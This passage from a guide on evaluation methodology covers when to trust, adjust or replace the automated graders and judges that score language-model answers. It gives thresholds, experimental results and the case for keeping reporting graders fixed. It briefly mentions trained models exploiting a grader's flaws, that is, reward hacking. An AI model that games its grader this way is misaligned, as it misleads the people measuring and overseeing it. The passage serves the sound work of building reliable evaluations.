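| Concern if a grader rejects more than two of twelve correct answers of one kind | Measured by Yue and Vance on one category of trivia |
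| Don't use a judge that gives over half of all answers the same score | Convention, from Zhang and Yang |
| Adjust the scale if old and new judges disagree on over 10% of passes and fails | Convention, from Zhang and Yang |
| Withdraw a benchmark with about 30% broken tasks | OpenAI's judgement in one case, with no stated cut-off |

Before training begins, the most useful threshold is the one for rejections. In Yue and Vance's experiments, when judges rejected at most two of the twelve correct answers about former states, the trained models lost no more than 12% of that category. When judges rejected seven or more, the models lost between 28% and 98%. Losses for four to six rejections ranged from 5% to 65%, which made the outcome hard to predict. A team can run a similar check by taking answers that the untrained model gives consistently, confirming that they are correct, and counting how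 many the grader rejects for each kind of question.

No experiment has established a false-accept rate ($F$) at which a grader should be retired, and there probably isn't a universal one. In the worked example, $F = 0.85$ leaves a grader nearly useless because $T$ is 0.95 and half the answers are wrong. A team can set its own limit by deciding how small an improvement it needs to detect. If an ordinary difference in $F$ between two models would change the score by as much as that improvement, the team can't rely on the grader to detect it.

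### The case against frequent replacement

Whenever a team replaces a grader, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones, and re-scoring fixes this only for models whose answers the team kept. If the team changes the model at the same time, it can't tell which change moved the score unless it has scored a fixed set of answers with both graders.

A new grader has had less scrutiny than the old one, whose flaws people may have spent years finding. SWE-bench Pro and Mistral-Small 3.2 both looked like reasonable upgrades. A known flaw that the team measures regularly can be safer than an unknown one, as long as nobody trains against it.

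Human labels are often the largest cost. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430. Those reviews only found the flaws and didn't produce a replacement. AI agents can now do part of this work. In the Pro audit, they found most of the problems that the engineers found, but missed many of the tests that were too easy to pass.

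These objections apply mainly to reporting graders, whose scores are meant to be compared over time. They are weaker for a training grader, because its scores don't need to be comparable between runs and freezing it gives the model longer to exploit it. A team can therefore update the training grader between rounds, pooling new comparisons with old ones, and keep the reporting grader fixed until an audit on current answers gives a reason to change it.
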